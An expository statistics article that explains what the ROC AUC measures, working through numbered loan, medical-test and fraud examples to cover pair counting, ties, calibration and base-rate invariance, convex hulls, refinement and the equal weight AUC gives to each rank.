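# What AUC measures: class separation, equal weighting of ranks, and fit to real decisions

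## How AUC is computed from a ranked list

AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a model ranks cases of one class above cases of another. Some authors call it AUROC, and medical researchers often call it the c-statistic. Credit scorers, radiologists and machine-learning researchers use it to compare models. A model that ranks every case of the wanted class above every other case has an AUC of 1. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5.

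AUC is usually used when a model gives each loan applicant, scan or card payment a score and a person acts on the high-scoring cases by granting the loan, recalling the patient or blocking the payment. The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which varies from one use to the next. People may therefore not settle the cut-off until they put the model to work, as David Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos note in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), but they usually want to choose between models before then. AUC lets them compare models without committing to a particular threshold, as Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri point out in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011).

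A positive is a case of the class the user is looking for, and a negative is a case of the other class. The model gives each case a score, and a higher score means the case is more likely to be positive. A case's rank is its place when all cases are sorted by score, with rank 1 for the highest. The user flags, or treats as positive, every case that scores above a chosen threshold. At a given threshold, the true positive rate (also called recall or sensitivity) is the fraction of positives flagged, and the false positive rate is the fraction of negatives flagged. The base rate is the fraction of all cases that are positive.

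### Ten loan applicants

Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. A lender scores ten applicants with two models. Five of the applicants will repay and five will default. The lender is looking for people who repay, so a repayer is a positive (1), a defaulter is a negative (0), and flagging someone means approving the loan. With the top-scoring applicant first, each model's string of labels reads:

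- Model A: 1011101000
- Model B: 1110001010

Lowering the threshold past one applicant at a time approves the top applicant, then the top two, and so on down the list. Each approval raises one of the two rates by 0.2.

| Approved | A: label | A: true positive rate | A: false positive rate | B: label | B: true positive rate | B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
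| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The ROC curve plots these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left corner and follows the labels in order, going up a fifth for every 1 and right a fifth for every 0. A perfect list (1111100000) goes straight up to the top left corner and then across, so the area under the curve is 1. Scores that carry no information give a curve close to the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

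### Why the area is a count of pairs

Only the steps to the right add area. Each is 0.2 wide and corresponds to one defaulter, and its height is the fraction of repayers ranked above that defaulter. For model A, the heights are 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 4.0, so the area is 0.2 × 4.0 = 0.80. For model B, they are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which sum to 3.6, so the area is 0.72.

Now pair every repayer with every defaulter, which makes 25 pairs, and call a pair correctly ordered if the repayer has the higher score. Model A's first defaulter has one repayer above, the next has four, and the other three have all five, so A orders 1 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 pairs correctly. The count for B is 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 18. Since 20/25 is 0.80 and 18/25 is 0.72, the area and the share of correct pairs are the same sum. (Particle physicists often plot the true negative rate against the true positive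 rate instead. Their area adds up the same pairs one repayer at a time and comes to the same number.)

The argument carries over to continuous scores. Write $S_1$ for the score of a random positive, $S_0$ for the score of a random negative, and $f_0$ for the density of the negatives' scores. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) contains a short version of the proof:

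$$\text{AUC} = \int \text{TPR}(t)\, f_0(t)\, dt = P(S_1 > S_0)$$

As the threshold $t$ decreases, the ROC curve moves right by the fraction of negatives with scores near $t$, and its height is the chance that a random positive scores above $t$. The product of the two is the chance that a random negative scores near $t$ and a random positive scores higher. Adding these products over all $t$ gives the area under the curve, which is therefore the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. This holds whatever the shapes of the two score distributions.

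Tied scores need a convention, and the standard one counts a tied pair as half. With $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, the general formula is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i \in \text{pos}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{neg}} \left[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$$

A tied pair counts as half because of the shape of the curve. Suppose model A had given its fifth and sixth applicants, a repayer and a defaulter, the same score. No threshold could then separate them, so the curve would go diagonally from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.8). This would cut off a triangle with an area of 0.02, lowering AUC to 0.78, or 19.5 pairs out of 25.

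Ties matter most when the scores are coarse. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) analyses one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients, 51 of them with disease, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Of the 2,958 pairs of one patient with disease and one without, 310 were ties. Scoring each pair 1, ½ or 0 and averaging gave 0.893, exactly the area under the ROC curve drawn with straight lines between its points. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attributed the gap to the coarse scale and expected it to shrink with finer ratings. A comparison between a doctor's five-point ratings and a model's continuous score can therefore slightly favour the model.

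The formula also requires at least one positive and one negative case, so AUC is undefined on a test set that lacks either. This can happen when someone splits a small data set into subgroups.

Credit scorers often report the Gini coefficient, which is AUC on a different scale:

$$\text{Gini} = 2\,\text{AUC} - 1$$

The Gini coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a ranking no better than chance. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) describes it as twice the net area between the ROC curve and the diagonal. It is also the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly, which is (20 − 5)/25 = 0.60 for model A and (18 − 7)/25 = 0.44 for model B. Gini and AUC always put two models in the same order. But a reader who confuses the two scales will badly misjudge a model, because 0.60 is a decent Gini and a poor AUC.

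### What AUC leaves out: probabilities and the base rate

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score or taking logarithms does not change it. *proxymate* (2026) proves this by noting that a strictly increasing function keeps the higher of two scores higher, so every pair keeps its order. The function must be strictly increasing because ties can change AUC. If a lender collapsed each model's scores into two bands, the top five applicants and the bottom five, the ties would lower model B's AUC from 0.72 to 0.60, though model A's would happen to stay at 0.80.

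This invariance makes it possible to compare a credit score, a radiologist's rating and a predicted probability on the same footing. But AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about nine in ten of the applicants it gives a 90 percent chance of repaying do repay. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show that a forecast can become miscalibrated without any change in its AUC. They simulated 5,000 cases with known true probabilities, then made two distorted versions of the forecast by halving and doubling its log odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability). A case with a true chance of 0.88 gets 0.73 in the halved version and 0.98 in the doubled one.

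All three versions had an AUC of 0.825. They also had the same accuracy, 0.769, at a cut-off of 0.5, because multiplying the log odds doesn't change a probability of 0.5. Multiplying a model's log odds by its calibration slope makes them roughly match the outcomes. The slope was 1.04 for the true forecast, 2.08 for the timid version and 0.52 for the overconfident one. A lender who approves anyone with more than a 90 percent chance of repaying would make quite different loans depending on the version used.

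However, someone with enough outcome data can recalibrate the scores without changing AUC. No strictly increasing adjustment will raise a low AUC, so improving it takes better data or a better model. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes AUC as the expected performance of an ideally calibrated version of the score, which may not be the version in use. Strictly increasing adjustments preserve a property called refinement, which is roughly how well the score sorts cases into groups with different chances of being positive.

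AUC is also unaffected by the base rate, because each of its two rates is computed within one class. If we replace each defaulter in model A's list with ten defaulters who have the same score, 200 of the 250 pairs are correctly ordered, and AUC is still 0.80. But the threshold that used to approve four repayers and one defaulter now approves four repayers and ten defaulters. Precision, the fraction of approved cases that are repayers, falls from 80 percent to 29 percent.

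Baygin and colleagues ran the same experiment on a larger scale. They drew 100 positives and 100 negatives from overlapping bell curves, then repeated each negative 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 0.5 to 0.01. AUC was 0.866 both times. Average precision, the mean of the precision values at each positive in the ranking, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. A random ranking of the second set would score about 0.011, so the model still did much better than chance. An AUC measured on a balanced test sample can thus hold in a population where positives are scarce, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the user will get there.

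AUC's invariance to class proportions is exact only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains. That is a reasonable assumption when a disease is more common in one town than another but looks the same in both. It is less reasonable for loans, because a recession that triples the number of defaults will probably also push some high-scoring applicants into default, which changes AUC.

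### Where the measure came from

Both invariances suited the fields in which AUC developed. It began in signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer tells a faint signal from noise. Hanley and McNeil credit Green and Swets with showing that the area under the curve equals the observer's success rate in an experiment where the observer is given two stimuli, one of pure noise and one containing a signal, and must say which is which. The experimenter decides how often the signal appears, so the base rate is uninformative, and the observer's sense that one stimulus is "more suspicious" need not be a probability.

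Lusted brought ROC analysis into radiology in 1971, according to *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists’ performance by visual search task*. Bamber then noticed that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the Wilcoxon (or Mann–Whitney) statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. Hanley and McNeil's paper explained the connection to radiologists, and Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, examined AUC as a performance measure for machine-learning algorithms. Flores and colleagues argue that AUC became popular in machine learning because researchers were mostly comparing architectures and optimisation methods without a specific deployment in mind.

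A lender approves applicants from the top of a ranked list down to some cutoff, and never has to pick out the repayer from a pair of one repayer and one defaulter. If one model's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that model is better at every threshold, so its higher AUC is a fair reason to prefer it whatever the cutoff. But the curves of A and B cross. B is better at the very top of the list, where it puts three repayers in a row, and A is better further down. AUC is higher for A because it counts every pair, and therefore every rank, equally. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) likewise warn in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that two classifiers with the same AUC may perform differently at the one threshold a user cares about. The relevance of a reported AUC therefore depends on whether the decision involves the order of random pairs from the whole list or only the order near the cutoff.

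## What AUC shows about the separation of two classes

AUC seems well suited to measuring how well a score separates two classes when the reader has no particular decision in mind. In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) argue against using AUC to judge classifiers, but they still call it "a coherent measure of separability between classes" because it depends only on the order of the scores. They add that it treats every rank as equally important.

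People mean different things by "separable". It can mean that one threshold puts every positive above it and every negative below, or that the two score distributions overlap only a little. It can also mean refinement, where the score sorts cases into groups whose true chances of being positive differ widely. A score can do well in one sense and badly in another, and AUC reflects each only under certain conditions.

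### A threshold that splits the classes perfectly

When AUC is 1, any threshold between the lowest positive and the highest negative separates the classes without error. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?*, point out that in most natural problems the available information does not allow perfect separation. In those problems the score distributions overlap, so every threshold misclassifies some cases.

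When AUC is below 1, it is a poor guide to how close a single threshold comes to separating the classes. For example, suppose 99 of 100 positives score above all 1,000 negatives, and the last positive scores below them all. That last positive ranks below the negative in 1,000 of the 100,000 positive-negative pairs, so AUC is 0.99. A doctor could catch 99 of the positives with no false alarms, but would have to flag all 1,100 people to catch the last one.

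### Overlap between two bell curves

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), AUC has a simple formula:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{s_0^2 + s_1^2}}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ and $s_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of the positives' scores, $m_0$ and $s_0$ are those of the negatives, and $\Phi(x)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives a short proof, which starts by subtracting a random negative's score from a random positive's. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, here with mean $m_1 - m_0$ and variance $s_0^2 + s_1^2$, and AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero.

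Baranovski uses an example with negatives centred on 0 and positives centred on 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The fraction inside the brackets is 1.5/√2 = 1.06, so AUC is 0.856. A threshold halfway between the means, at 0.75, flags 77 percent of the positives and 23 percent of the negatives. The Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is about 0.55 at this threshold.

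When the standard deviations are equal, the formula can also be inverted to give the distance between the means, which is √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC) standard deviations. The mammography paper uses this relationship to simulate data with a chosen AUC. A reader can also use it to picture a reported AUC as two bell curves. In the table, the overlap is the area under both curves, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values.

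| AUC | Distance between means (standard deviations) | Overlap | Share of each class on the wrong side of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 36% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.55 | 28% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.36 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.10 | 5% |

Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, suggest the word "strong" for an AUC between 0.85 and 0.95. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.90 the curves still share more than a third of their area, and a threshold midway between their means misclassifies nearly one case in five.

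### An AUC of 0.5 from classes that differ

The table applies only when the two curves have the same width. Suppose a blood measurement averages 0 in both healthy and sick people, with a standard deviation of 1 in the healthy and 3 in the sick, because the illness raises some patients' readings and lowers others'. The means are equal, so the formula gives an AUC of Φ(0) = 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

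The measurement is still useful. The two densities cross at about 1.57 on either side of the mean, and readings beyond those points are more common among the sick. A doctor who flags those readings identifies 60 percent of the sick and wrongly flags 12 percent of the healthy, for a Youden index of 0.48. If the doctor ranks people by their distance from the mean instead of by the raw reading, AUC rises to (2/π) arctan 3, or about 0.80.

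The raw AUC is 0.5 because the ROC curve runs above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, by equal areas. A threshold at +1.57 flags 30 percent of the sick and 6 percent of the healthy, a Youden index of 0.24. A threshold at −1.57 flags 70 percent of the sick and 94 percent of the healthy, a Youden index of −0.24. Baranovski proves that the Youden index is never negative if a higher score never makes a case less likely to be positive. That condition fails here because the chance of illness falls as the reading rises towards the mean and climbs again beyond it. A ROC curve that dips clearly below the diagonal is a sign that a higher score sometimes means a lower chance of being positive.

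*An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates two hypotheses. The weak one is that AUC is 0.5. The strong one is that the whole ROC curve lies on the diagonal, which means that the two distributions are identical. For normally distributed scores, the weak hypothesis requires only equal means, while the strong one also requires equal standard deviations. Dowd and colleagues add that researchers sometimes misdescribe a test of the weak hypothesis as a test for different medians. Two groups can have the same median and an AUC other than 0.5, or different medians and an AUC of exactly 0.5.

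The cancellation can also prevent someone from building a useful score by maximising AUC. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) considers several normally distributed measurements combined into one weighted sum. If the two classes have the same mean on every measurement, every choice of weights gives an AUC of 0.5. The classes may still differ greatly in how widely the measurements spread or how they vary together, but ranking the weighted sum from high to low cannot exploit those differences.

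### The convex hull of a ROC curve

In the blood test the score points the wrong way over half its range. Milder versions of the same fault leave a dent in the ROC curve, and a user can repair a dent without collecting any new data. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives an example of a curve with an AUC of 0.5 whose convex hull has an area of 0.75. The convex hull is the lowest curve that lies on or above the ROC curve and never bends upwards. It works like a string pulled tight over the top of the curve from corner to corner. (Mathematicians would call this shape concave, and some authors do.)

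One way to get those two areas is to put half of the positives at the top of the list, then all the negatives, then the other half of the positives. The ROC curve rises to 0.5, runs flat to the right-hand edge and then rises to 1, so the area under it is 0.5. The hull goes straight from (0, 0.5) to (1, 1), which adds a triangle with an area of 0.25.

Hand explains that a user can reach the points on that straight line by choosing randomly between two thresholds. A user who always flags the top group and tosses a coin to decide whether to flag everyone else gets a false positive rate of 0.5 and a true positive rate of 0.75. The threshold in the middle of the flat stretch has the same false positive rate but a true positive rate of only 0.5. Hand also shows that a threshold inside a dent is never the best choice, whatever the relative severity of the two kinds of error.

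The slope of the ROC curve at a threshold is the likelihood ratio there, which is the density of positives at that score divided by the density of negatives. Gneiting and Vogel explain that the curve has no dents exactly when this ratio, and with it the chance of being positive, never falls as the score rises. If the scores in each class are normally distributed but the standard deviations differ, the curve always has a dent, though it may be too small to matter.

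In a data set, the standard repair is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It goes through the ranked cases and, wherever a lower-scoring group has a higher share of positives than the group above it, merges the two and gives them one probability. The ROC curve of the merged scores is the convex hull of the original. For model A's ten applicants (1011101000), the algorithm produces four groups, with repayment rates of 100, 75, 50 and 0 percent, and the area rises from 0.80 to 0.88. For model B (1110001010), the area rises from 0.72 to 0.84, so the gap between the models shrinks from 0.08 to 0.04.

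Those gains make both models look better than they are, because the algorithm fits the groups to the same ten outcomes that it then scores. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, note that ROC curves from real data almost always have dents. They recommend drawing the hull, since ranking by score makes sense only if a higher score means a higher chance of the outcome. In a large sample, the curve and its hull nearly coincide if the score is sensible, and a wide gap means that the score ranks some cases in the wrong order.

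The hull can still miss some of the separation between the classes, because merging neighbouring groups never reorders them. For the blood test with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the area under the hull is only about 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the ranking by distance from the mean. In the list with positives at both ends, flagging the top and the bottom would separate the classes perfectly, but the area under the hull is 0.75.

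### Refinement

Refinement is a fair measure of such scores because it does not depend on the numbers that label the groups. The idea comes from work on weather forecasting. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) considers well-calibrated forecasters who announce a probability of rain each day. These forecasters can still differ in how useful they are. One who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days are more likely to be rainy.

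DeGroot and Fienberg call forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who hears only A's forecasts could imitate B's with the help of a random device. Write $\nu_A(x)$ for the fraction of days on which A announces the probability $x$, and $h(y \mid x)$ for the chance that the device announces $y$ after hearing $x$. The device must satisfy two conditions for every $y$:

$$\sum_x h(y \mid x)\,\nu_A(x) = \nu_B(y), \qquad \sum_x h(y \mid x)\,x\,\nu_A(x) = y\,\nu_B(y)$$

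The condition on the left makes the device announce each probability as often as B does. The condition on the right keeps the device calibrated, meaning that it rains on a fraction $y$ of the days when the device announces $y$.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, forecaster A is always right, and forecaster B announces an 80 percent chance of rain on half of the days and 20 percent on the rest. A random device can turn A's forecasts into forecasts like B's. When A forecasts rain, the device gives 80 percent four times out of five and 20 percent otherwise, and when A forecasts a dry day, it does the reverse. Its forecasts match B's in frequency and accuracy. No device could turn B's forecasts into A's, because a random step cannot add information. A forecaster who is always certain and always right is at least as refined as any other, and one who always gives the long-run frequency is the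 least refined.

DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, compares the device to a noisy channel and explains that anyone choosing whether to hear A or B should prefer the more refined forecaster, whatever decision they face and whatever they stand to gain or lose. He describes the theory as essentially a reformulation of David Blackwell's work of the early 1950s on comparing statistical experiments. Blackwell calls one experiment sufficient for another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second, and DeGroot and Fienberg prove that for well-calibrated forecasters this is the same relation as refinement. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) states the condition without the device. The chance of rain given B's forecast is the average, over the days when B makes that forecast, of the chances given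 A's forecasts.

This relation is so strong that it cannot rank many pairs of forecasters. If neither forecaster is a blurred version of the other, which one is better to consult depends on the decision.

### ROC dominance and its converse

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that one calibrated forecast is sharper than another if and only if its ROC curve is superior, meaning that it lies on or above the other everywhere. Informally, a sharper forecast has probabilities closer to 0 and 1, and DeGroot and Fienberg describe greater refinement in much the same terms. A superior curve has at least as much area under it, so when two calibrated models can be ranked by refinement, the more refined one has an AUC at least as high. To this extent AUC is a sound measure of refinement, and Hand and Anagnostopoulos are right to use the two terms together.

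*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) defines dominance between forecasts by their hulls, because one hull can lie above another even where the raw curves do not. Neither model A nor model B dominates the other, whether we compare hulls or raw curves, because B's hull is higher at the far left and A's is higher from a false positive rate of 0.2.

When two models' ROC curves cross, comparing their AUCs does not determine which model separates the classes better. In one example of how much AUC can hide, two models score the same population, in which half of the cases are positive.

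- Model X sorts the cases into two equal halves. In one half 80 percent are positive, and in the other 20 percent are.
- Model Z picks out 30 percent of the cases, all of them positive. Of the remaining 70 percent, two in seven are positive.

Flagging X's better half gives a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Flagging Z's certain group gives a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0. Each model's ROC curve joins its point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines, and the area under each curve is 0.80. The curves cross at a false positive rate of one sixth. Z's curve is higher to the left of that point, and X's is higher to the right.

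Per 1,000 cases, X produces 100 false alarms and 100 missed positives at its natural threshold, while Z produces 200 missed positives and no false alarms. Both models make 200 errors, and both have a Youden index of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.4 between the scores of positives and negatives. But a surgeon who operates only when the chance of disease is above 90 percent could operate on 300 patients using Z and none using X, because nobody in X's higher-scoring half has more than an 80 percent chance. A clinic that sends people home only when their chance of disease is below 25 percent could discharge 500 people using X and none using Z, because Z's uncertain group has a 29 percent chance. Since each model is more useful for one of these decisions, neither model's scores could be produced by adding noise to the other's.

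A measure of refinement that gives every model a single number has to strike some balance between the surgeon and the clinic. DeGroot and Fienberg show that any proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which honest probabilities earn the best expected score, splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. For the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, the refinement part is the average of $q(1-q)$ over all cases, where $q$ is the share of positives in a case's group. Lower is better. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, regard this part as the evidence of expertise, since a forecaster can always make the calibration part arbitrarily small. For the two models it comes to:

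$$X:\ 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.160, \qquad Z:\ 0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{7} \times \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.143$$

Z is better on this measure because its top group contains only certain positives. The two measures can disagree even when the AUCs are not tied. If Z identified only 29 percent of all cases as certain positives and left the other positives in the larger group, its AUC would drop to 0.79, below X's, but its refinement loss would be 0.148, still better than X's.

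In practice the two measures often agree. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined entries in a forecasting contest and found a strong association between AUC and the discrimination part of the Brier score, which rises as the refinement loss falls. AUC was only weakly associated with the whole Brier score, because the whole score also penalises poor calibration.

Their data on solar flares show why it helps to assess class separation and calibration separately. Over 577 days in 2016 and 2017, a forecast from the Korean Space Weather Agency was well calibrated but separated flare days from quiet days poorly. One from Trinity College Dublin separated them better but was badly calibrated. The Korean forecast had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193. After recalibration to the same data, the Dublin forecast would have scored about 0.159 and the Korean one about 0.176. The Dublin forecast had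 the better ROC curve even before recalibration, so for anyone able to recalibrate, the ROC curves are the more useful comparison.

### Gaps between scores

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. A test that gives every healthy person 0.49 and every sick person 0.51 has an AUC of 1, and so does a test that gives them 0.01 and 0.99. If the laboratory's equipment adds normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each reading, the AUC of the first test falls to Φ(0.02/0.071), about 0.61, while that of the second stays at 1 to many decimal places.

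The size of the gap between two classes' scores matters only on a meaningful scale, such as a concentration in the blood or a calibrated probability. On such a scale, a high AUC does not show that the classes will stay separated if measurements become noisier.

### One score on one population

An AUC depends on both the score and the cases in the sample. In the blood test example, the same readings gave an AUC of 0.5 when ranked one way and 0.80 when ranked another, so a low AUC is only weak evidence that the classes themselves are hard to tell apart. Changing the base rate alone leaves AUC unchanged, but including a new kind of negative case can change it.

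In Baranovski's bell curves, negatives centre on 0 and positives on 1.5, which gives an AUC of 0.856. Suppose the negatives are 1,000 patients with similar symptoms but a different illness, and a researcher adds 9,000 healthy volunteers whose scores centre on −3, with the same standard deviation of 1. A random positive outscores a random volunteer 99.93 percent of the time. AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, so the new AUC is the weighted average of the two figures, 0.1 × 0.856 + 0.9 × 0.9993 = 0.985. At a threshold of 0.75, the test still detects 77 percent of positives and gives about 227 false alarms among the patients with similar symptoms. The volunteers add about one more. Despite the higher AUC, the test works no better for a clinic that sees only people with symptoms.

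The same caution applies to comparing one score's AUC across two groups of people. Baranovski's example is a pretrial risk score with a single rule, such as detaining everyone who scores above 7. The rule can fall at a different place in each group's distribution, so each group's AUC may largely reflect thresholds that the court never uses. Suppose one group's scores follow the bell curves centred on 0 and 1.5, and the other group's follow the same curves moved down by 1. Both groups have an AUC of 0.856. At a shared threshold of 0.75, the Youden index is 0.55 in the first group and 0.36 in the second, where that threshold flags only 40 percent of the positives.

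## The weight AUC gives to each rank

AUC averages over the whole ranked list, including positions where no court or lender would set a threshold. Writing it in terms of ranks lets us calculate how much each position counts.

### The average rank of the positives

Number the cases from the top, with rank 1 for the highest score, and write $\bar r_1$ for the average rank of the positives. Then

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\bar r_1 - (n_1+1)/2}{n_0}$$

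If the $n_1$ positives filled the top $n_1$ places, their average rank would be $(n_1+1)/2$. Their actual average rank exceeds this by the average number of negatives ranked above a positive. Dividing that excess by $n_0$, the number of negatives, gives the average share of negatives ranked above a positive, and AUC is one minus that share.

Model A's repayers have ranks 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, which average 4. If all five repayers were ranked at the top, their average would be 3, so each repayer has on average one of the five defaulters ranked above them, and AUC is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Model B's repayers have ranks 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9, which average 4.4. That is 1.4 more than 3, so AUC is 1 − 1.4/5 = 0.72.

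Statisticians usually number the ranks from the bottom and add them up, which gives the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic $W$. Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2021), in *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking*, state the relation as

$$W = n_1 n_0\,\text{AUC} + \frac{n_1(n_1+1)}{2}$$

Model A's repayers have ranks 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4, counting from the bottom, which add up to 35. Subtracting 15 gives 20, the number of correctly ordered pairs.

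Both formulas are linear in the ranks, so only the total matters. A list with repayers at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from the top (1111000001) has the same total as model A's list, and so the same AUC of 0.80. A lender making four loans would much prefer this list because all four would go to repayers, but model A's list would be much better for a lender trying to reach every repayer.

### Correcting one mistake

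The smallest possible improvement to a list is to swap a negative with the positive just below it. Exactly one pair changes from wrong to right, so AUC rises by $1/(n_1 n_0)$. Beam (2023) points out in *Resolving power* that the gain is the same wherever the two cases are in the list. In model A's list (1011101000), swapping the second and third applicants raises AUC from 0.80 to 0.84, and so does swapping the sixth and seventh.

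AUC rises by the same amount when a positive case moves past a given number of negatives, wherever in the ranking the move happens. Suppose a bank ranks 10,000 payments, ten of them fraudulent. Moving a fraud from 101st place to first, past 100 legitimate payments, corrects the order of 100 of the 99,900 pairs of fraudulent and legitimate payments and adds about 0.001 to AUC. Moving a fraud from last place to 9,900th, also past 100 legitimate payments, adds the same amount. A bank with staff to check only 50 payments catches one more fraud after the first change and no more after the second.

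Clémençon and Vayatis, in *Ranking the Best Instances*, object that AUC does not distinguish between two models that make the same number of ranking mistakes in very different parts of the list. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that in any list without ties, correcting a misordered pair of neighbours raises AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the list, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve rises more when the pair is nearer the top. Their proof also shows that swapping neighbours changes who gets flagged only at the threshold between them.

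### A threshold at a random case

AUC is also an average over thresholds. It equals the average share of negatives left unflagged when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. Hand and Anagnostopoulos start from this form in their 2013 paper. For model A, the shares are 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.80. For model B, they are 1, 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.72.

The threshold can also fall at a random negative, or at a random case from the whole list, as Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, explain by taking the two classes in turn:

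- At the score of a random positive, the true positive rate averages ½, because on average half of the positives score higher. The false positive rate averages 1 − AUC.
- At the score of a random negative, the true positive rate averages AUC and the false positive rate averages ½.

The Youden index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, averages AUC − ½ whether the threshold is the score of a random positive or a random negative. It therefore has the same average when the threshold is the score of a random case from any mixture of positives and negatives.

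Other averages behave in much the same way. Hand and Anagnostopoulos show that if the threshold falls at a random case from the whole list, the average fraction of cases classified correctly is

$$\frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2}{2} + 2p(1-p)\,\text{AUC}$$

where $p$ is the base rate. For the ten applicants this gives 0.65 for model A and 0.61 for model B. The base rate is the same for two models tested on the same cases, so the average puts them in the same order as AUC does.

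These ways of choosing a threshold give matching results but spread the thresholds differently. Thresholds set at the scores of random positives cluster near the top of the list if the model is good, so their positions depend on the model. Thresholds set at the scores of random cases from the whole list fall evenly over the ranks for every model, so this is the method that gives each rank a weight fixed in advance.

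### The average Youden index

Baranovski turns the random-case version into a sum. Write $J_k$ for the Youden index of flagging the top $k$ of $n$ cases, all with different scores. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_{n-1}}{n}$$

A threshold at the score of the case ranked $k$ counts that case as half flagged, so the threshold's Youden index is the average of $J_{k-1}$ and $J_k$. Averaging these indices over all $n$ cases gives each of $J_1$ to $J_{n-1}$ a weight of $1/n$. The end values $J_0$ and $J_n$ add nothing, because the Youden index is zero when nobody or everybody is flagged.

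For the ten applicants, $J_k$ is the share of repayers approved minus the share of defaulters approved when the lender makes $k$ loans.

| Loans made ($k$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
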